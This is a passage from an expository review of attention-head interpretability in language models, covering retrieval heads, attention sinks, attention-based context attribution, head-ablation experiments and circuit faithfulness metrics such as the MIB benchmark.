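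Information about the German words can also move to tokens outside the German sentence. Fuxa and Macháček, for example, put the translation instruction after the source text in their prompt. The model could collect the sentence's meaning at those instruction tokens and read it from there, so a low attention weight on the German words doesn't show that the translation hardly depends on them.

### Where the reference comes from

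The best-known label for attention heads is "retrieval head". The usual test hides a short statement, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, follow the original definition and give a head *h* a score of 1 at step *t* if it meets two conditions:

$$S(h,t) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; i^* \in \text{needle} \;\text{ and }\; x_{i^*} = \hat{y}_t, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

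Here *i\** is the position with the head's largest weight, *x* is the text so far and ŷ is the token the model generates. If the needle is "the key is under the blue pot", a head scores 1 when the model writes "blue" and the head's largest weight is on "blue" in the needle.

This reference avoids two problems from translation. Nobody has to judge which words correspond, because the researchers planted the answer. Force decoding is also unnecessary, because the model's own output determines which word to look for. However, the definition covers only copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this definition can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, and cites evidence that heads found this way transfer poorly to other kinds of text.

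When the answer is in another language, copying no longer identifies the source word, so researchers need word alignments again. They now often get them from a language model, as Fuxa and Macháček did with GPT-5-mini. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested how much the choice of aligner mattered by ranking heads with links from GPT-4.1 and then from a Qwen3 model. The top 50 heads were the same for English, and 48 of the 50 were the same for Chinese.

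Two aligners can agree and both be wrong, so a person also checked 50 English–Chinese examples. The aligner had linked text to the needle that didn't translate it, instead of leaving that text unlinked. Words with no counterpart are an old problem in word alignment, and a second aligner that made the same error would not reveal it.

### What the score leaves out

The retrieval score resembles the match score of Koehn and Knowles, since both use only the largest attention weight. Lin and colleagues applied the retrieval score at every step instead of averaging it over a dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were retrieving at an average step, but 238 did so at some point.

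They then compared the active heads at each step with the 20 heads that retrieve most often overall. The Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when they enlarged the fixed set to 100 heads. They conclude that even a larger fixed set misses most of the active heads.

The figures suggest the opposite. If all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the similarity would be 13/100, or 0.13. The measured 0.12 is close to that maximum, so the top 100 must contain nearly all the active heads. For the top 20, a similarity of 0.35 corresponds to roughly eight or nine of the 13. The active heads change from step to step, but mostly within a fixed pool. As with AER, the score depends on set size, which can itself produce a low value.

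A more basic problem is that the score measures only where a head attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head that, during translation, attends to the matching word in the other language. The head helped the model translate overall, but attending to the matching word did not always directly raise the logit of the correct prediction.

Gema and colleagues therefore multiply the attention weight by what the head writes. For a source position *j* and an answer word *y*, the contribution is

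$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u_y^{\top} W^O v_j$$

where *v_j* is the value vector, *W^O* is the head's output matrix, and *u_y* is the vector that turns the model's final state into the logit of *y*. This goes a step beyond the norms of Kobayashi and colleagues, because it counts only the part of the vector that affects the answer word. In one illustration, the needle mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Yuki". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favours "Yuki". Another has a weight of only 0.08 there and adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". (The formula ignores any changes that later layers make to what the head wrote.)

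To score a head, they take its contribution from the needle and subtract its contribution from an equally long stretch of average text elsewhere. They tested this by disabling the 50 highest-ranked heads of Qwen3-8B on questions whose answers the model can't copy. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1:

| Heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 with the highest retrieval scores | 0.292 |
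| 50 with the most extra attention to the needle | 0.148 |
| 50 with the highest logit contribution from the needle | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The main comparison is 0.000 against 0.292, but only about half of that gap comes from measuring the heads' output. The other half comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, which also works with plain attention weights, as the third row shows. Disabling the heads picked by the logit measure did more damage than disabling those picked by attention in three of six models, and about equal damage in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, attention did better. Disabling 20 heads there left a score of 0.118 with attention and 0.369 with the logit measure. Attention is a reasonable guide to which heads matter, but a less reliable one than the logit measure.

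Disabling heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it, so the test could be circular. Gema and colleagues checked this by disabling heads that contribute strongly to the same answer but mostly from outside the needle. This had about as little effect as disabling random heads.

### Attention sinks and the choice of heads

Any extraction rule for a language model has to account for attention sinks, tokens that receive large weights although they carry little content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The survey defines a sink by the mismatch between its weight and its contribution, but one common detection method uses only one criterion, a total weight far above average. This method can't distinguish a sink from a token whose content many heads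 use.

Sinks seem to work like the end token in translation models by letting a head add almost nothing. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by gradual refinement, the sink token consistently has the shortest value vector, as it does in ordinary language models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

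A heatmap can still be misleading without the attention sink. If a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the first token, 0.06 on "Buch" and 0.04 on everything else, removing the first token and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives "Buch" 0.60. The head then appears to rely on "Buch", although it may have been nearly inactive.

Sinks in translation models and decoder-only models can differ in what they contain. An encoder's end token can store information about the whole sentence. If a decoder-only model begins every prompt with the same start token, that token's vectors are always the same, because no later token can affect them. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, mentions a recent argument that sinks encode global information that shapes the output. A fixed start token can't encode information about the particular prompt, but later sinks, such as those on parts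 of an image, could.

The choice of heads matters as much as the choice of layer and step did in translation models. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), researchers averaged the weights over all 32 layers of a language model that translated "Heute gehe ich in den Park." into English. Nearly every English token pointed to the same German word, "in", and they concluded that extracting word alignments from the weights wasn't feasible. Fuxa and Macháček got a very different result with Gemma-4 by selecting heads. The table gives the share of words in held-out examples whose largest weight fell on the source word that GPT-5-mini had linked:

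| Translation from English to | Eight selected heads | All 336 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |

The two studies used different models and processed the weights differently, so the selection of heads can't explain the whole difference between their results. But within the second study, selecting different heads changed the result by more than 20 points.

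That difference hardly affected the translations. Fuxa and Macháček's English–German system scored 0.885 on an automatic quality measure with all 336 heads and 0.879 with the selected eight. Using all the heads increased the average delay by only a tenth of a second, not counting computing time. As with AER and BLEU, a large gain in agreement with reference links made little difference to the task the links were used for.

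### Attributing an answer to its context

People who ask a language model about a set of documents often want to know which passage its answer came from. This can mean a passage that supports the answer (plausibility), which a reader can check without knowing anything about the model, or a passage that the model used (faithfulness).

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define use by removal: a passage influenced the answer if removing it makes the answer less probable. Their method, AT2, gives passage *i* the score

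$$\tau_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, A_{h,i}$$

where *A* is the attention that head *h* pays to the passage while the model writes the answer, and θ is a coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and produced 32 versions of each, removing every token of the context with a probability of one half. They then fitted θ so that the total score of the remaining tokens predicted how probable the original answer still was.

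One test of AT2 removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. Another removed random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower it most. AT2 did about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer, and it took less than half the time of a single run of the model. Simply averaging the attention heads worked much worse, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. When asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, that model answered 21 yards. AT2 highlighted words related to the field goals, while the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

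This improves on choosing heads by their agreement with human links, because the reference is the model's own behaviour and the test examples are separate from the training examples. Coefficients learned from general instructions also worked about as well as those learned from the task.

One weakness from the work of Moradi and colleagues recurs in AT2, which learns to predict the effects of removing text and is also tested by removing text. Texts with half of their tokens missing are also unlike anything a user would write. A head that always attends to the right passage but writes nothing useful could still get a high coefficient, because its attention weights predict the effect of removal. AT2 can therefore identify influential passages without showing which heads carried the information, much as SHIFT-AET recovered alignments without taking part in the translation.

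*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) tests an attention-based attribution method by removing the passages it picked, using 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. The log-probability of the answers changed a great deal, which the paper interprets as a sign that the attributions are reliable. But a large change is weak evidence without a comparison, because removing any passage of similar length may also have an effect. The two tests of AT2 avoid this problem by comparing methods on the same examples.

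Removal also works less well when the model already knows the answer. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, the model may attend to it heavily and still give the same answer without it. A similar problem arises when a translation model can predict a word from the target prefix, but here the knowledge is in the model's weights, which a heatmap of the input cannot show. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a rule for separating the passages' contribution from the model's own knowledge. The rule removes one passage at a time, converts the resulting drops in the answer's probability into shares, and counts a passage as a source only if its share is at least average. If no removal lowers the probability, the rule attributes the answer entirely to the model's own knowledge.

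Redundant passages can make this rule give wrong results, as they can with masking tests. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, and the rule would attribute the answer to the model's own knowledge. The rule can also exaggerate small effects. If removing one passage lowers the log-probability by 0.01 and removing each of the others doesn't lower it, that one passage gets a share of 100%.

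### What happens when heads are disabled

The strongest evidence for retrieval heads comes from switching them off. These are the results in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026):

| Model | Heads disabled | Recall before | Retrieval heads disabled | Random other heads disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

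OLMo-2 needs these heads to find the needle, while Qwen2.5 can often find it without them. The researchers call the OLMo-2 result a double dissociation, but that would require a second task that the retrieval heads don't affect. Gema and colleagues provide two such tasks, finding that models with their top heads disabled still recalled facts from training and did arithmetic about as well as before.

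Random heads are also a fairly weak control, because they can come from layers that matter less. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, compared each set of retrieval heads with the same number of other heads from the same layers. Disabling the retrieval heads still did more damage. The study also selected the heads on one set of inputs and tested them on another, whereas translation researchers often chose the best layer on the test set itself.

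These experiments don't directly test the attention weights, because switching off a head removes everything it does, including any contribution unrelated to the needle. Gema and colleagues used a narrower intervention, replacing the head's query vector with its average over other prompts. The head still produces an output, but the query that helps set its attention weights no longer depends on the current question. This is closer to the method of Moradi and colleagues, who altered the weights.

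A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and others can take over from a disabled one. When Lin and colleagues disabled five or more of the heads that were retrieving at a given step, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the 20 most frequent retrieval heads began retrieving in their place. These replacements didn't preserve accuracy, which fell from 1.0 to 0.0 in Llama 3.1 8B by the time they had disabled 20 heads. But because other heads can take over, seeing no change after disabling a single head is poor evidence that the model wasn't using it.

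### Heads that align words and heads that translate

Liu and colleagues, who named the token alignment heads that Fuxa and Macháček use, also disabled them. This made translation much worse, while disabling random other heads had little effect. They found such heads in every model they examined, and largely the same heads were active for different language pairs. Disabling them had varying effects on other multilingual tasks. The link between alignment and translation therefore has better support in large language models than it had in translation models, where researchers mostly only compared weights with human links.

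In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) picked heads by their effect rather than their attention weights. They gave a model five example translations followed by a new sentence, then spoiled the examples by either putting the translations in the wrong languages or replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. For each head, they replaced its output on the spoiled prompt with its average output on good prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct next token recovered.

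About 1% of the heads accounted for most of the recovery. Mostly different heads mattered for the two kinds of damage, so Lasnier and colleagues call one group language heads and the other translation heads. Disabling as few as 1% of them made translations substantially worse, and disabling random heads did not have the same effect. But neither group included the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had found in a Qwen model.

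Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two studies, and their method shows why. Both prompts contain the same sentence to translate, so a head that looks up "Buch" when the model writes "book" probably does the same job in both and can't explain the difference between them. Averaging a head's output over many prompts also removes any information specific to "Buch". The method finds heads that recognize the task but would miss heads that look up individual words, even if the model needs both. Failing to find alignment heads this way is therefore not evidence that they don't exist.

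*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) first identifies heads that affect translation and only then examines their attention. It labels them source heads, which attend to the text to be translated; indicator heads, which attend to words such as "English" or to colons; and positional heads, which spread their attention evenly. This order avoids assuming that a head matters because of what it attends to, but the labels still describe only what the heads attend to.

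A head's label can also be too narrow. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that disabling the ten heads that contributed most to translation also weakened the preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, in both models and all eight languages. Those heads evidently do something that translation needs, but what they do may not be specific to translation.

### Faithfulness scores for circuits

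Some researchers look for a whole circuit: a small set of components, and connections between them, that performs a task. A standard example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they disable everything outside it and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

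$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than an alternative, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit on its own, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. If *m* is 4.0 for the full model, 3.4 for the circuit and 1.0 for the disabled model, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0), or 80%.

A researcher can disable a component by setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input, and this choice can change the faithfulness score. Suppose another method leaves the circuit's preference at 3.4 but raises the disabled model's to 2.5. Faithfulness for the same circuit is then 0.9/1.5, or 60%. It can also exceed 100% if the parts outside the circuit were reducing the model's preference for the right answer.

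*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the faithfulness score of a well-known circuit for the "Mary and John" task depends heavily on details of the procedure, as with AER and null links. The score changed when the researchers disabled connections instead of components. It was systematically lower when they replaced activations with values from other inputs instead of averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when they disabled components. It also rose steadily with the number of examples in the average. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

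Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make such results comparable. It fixes the models, the tasks and the inputs that supply the replacement values, and it keeps one test set private. Each method must produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. The benchmark reports two scores because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two aims. The first score is the average faithfulness over all sizes, which rewards finding the parts that help. The second is the average distance of faithfulness from 100%, which rewards reproducing the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Raising a circuit's faithfulness from 100% to 120% therefore improves the first score but worsens the second.

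The replacement values come from other real inputs, which reduces the problem of unnatural states but doesn't remove it, as Grant and colleagues' disc example shows.

A second part of MIB uses a stricter test, in which a hypothesis has to predict the new output. If certain features of a model's state represent carrying the one, then replacing them during 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32, and any other change counts as a failure. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method passed this test at most 65% of the time. The altered-attention tests for translation were more lenient because they counted any change to a word as a pass. A comparable test would swap in the attention-weighted vector from a sentence about a letter and require "book" to become "letter".

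### Models with a known answer

A high faithfulness score still doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one. Researchers would need to know the true circuit, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to find a unique or provably correct one in a real model. They can instead build a model whose circuit is already known. A program called Tracr does this by compiling an algorithm, written in a special language, into the weights of a transformer. But these weights look nothing like those that training produces, and *InterpBench* (2024) argues that this threatens any conclusion drawn from such models. *InterpBench* therefore uses a new transformer, trained to carry out the same algorithm through the same circuit, which has more realistic weights.

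The sequence-reversal task of Pruthi and colleagues was the nearest equivalent in the work on translation. It determined which input symbol was correct for each output, but not how the network would use that symbol.

MIB includes one model of this kind, trained on the "Mary and John" task, along with ordinary models that do the same task. For the known circuit, the score below is the probability that a true connection ranks above a false one (higher is better, and 0.5 is chance). For the ordinary models, the score is the average distance from 100% faithfulness (lower is better).

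| Method for finding the circuit | Known circuit | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replace each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, values from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Refined gradient estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

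The method that is best on GPT-2 is the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method may have suffered because it is slow and they gave it fewer examples. Across the ten methods with both scores, the rank correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 is about zero, and leaving out that method raises it only to about 0.35. On this evidence, success on the known circuit is a poor predictor of success on GPT-2. The two columns also use different scores, so the low correlation may be due to the measure as well as the model. Results don't match very well between ordinary models either, as the same method's results on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 show.

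On GPT-2, the plain gradient estimate scores far better with values from other inputs than with averages (0.03 against 0.29). But the benchmark also tests circuits with values from other inputs, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this favours methods that use such values to find circuits. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on any ablation, averages do slightly better. Part of the apparent advantage may therefore come from using the same intervention to find a circuit and to grade it.

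The method in the last row is the closest to reading attention weights. It keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, an idea similar to ALTI+. It beats random selection on most tasks, but on the "Mary and John" task it does worse than random in two of the four ordinary models, Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1. Measuring vectors without intervening can therefore be informative, but it cannot reliably replace an experiment.

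Later work has built on the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries improved on earlier circuit-finding methods by combining several of them and by dropping components whose contributions were unstable. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen circuit-finding methods in one program and checks their circuits with six different diagnostics and matched baselines. Using several diagnostics is safer than relying on one faithfulness score, although they can all miss the same problems if they disable components in similar ways.

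More known-answer models would help, but they may be easier to analyse than ordinary ones. Researchers train them to confine a task to a chosen circuit, whereas ordinary training does nothing to prevent spare components from doing the same job. For example, when Lin and colleagues disabled some retrieval heads, others took over. A method that seems to work well on a model without such backups could easily miss them in an ordinary one.
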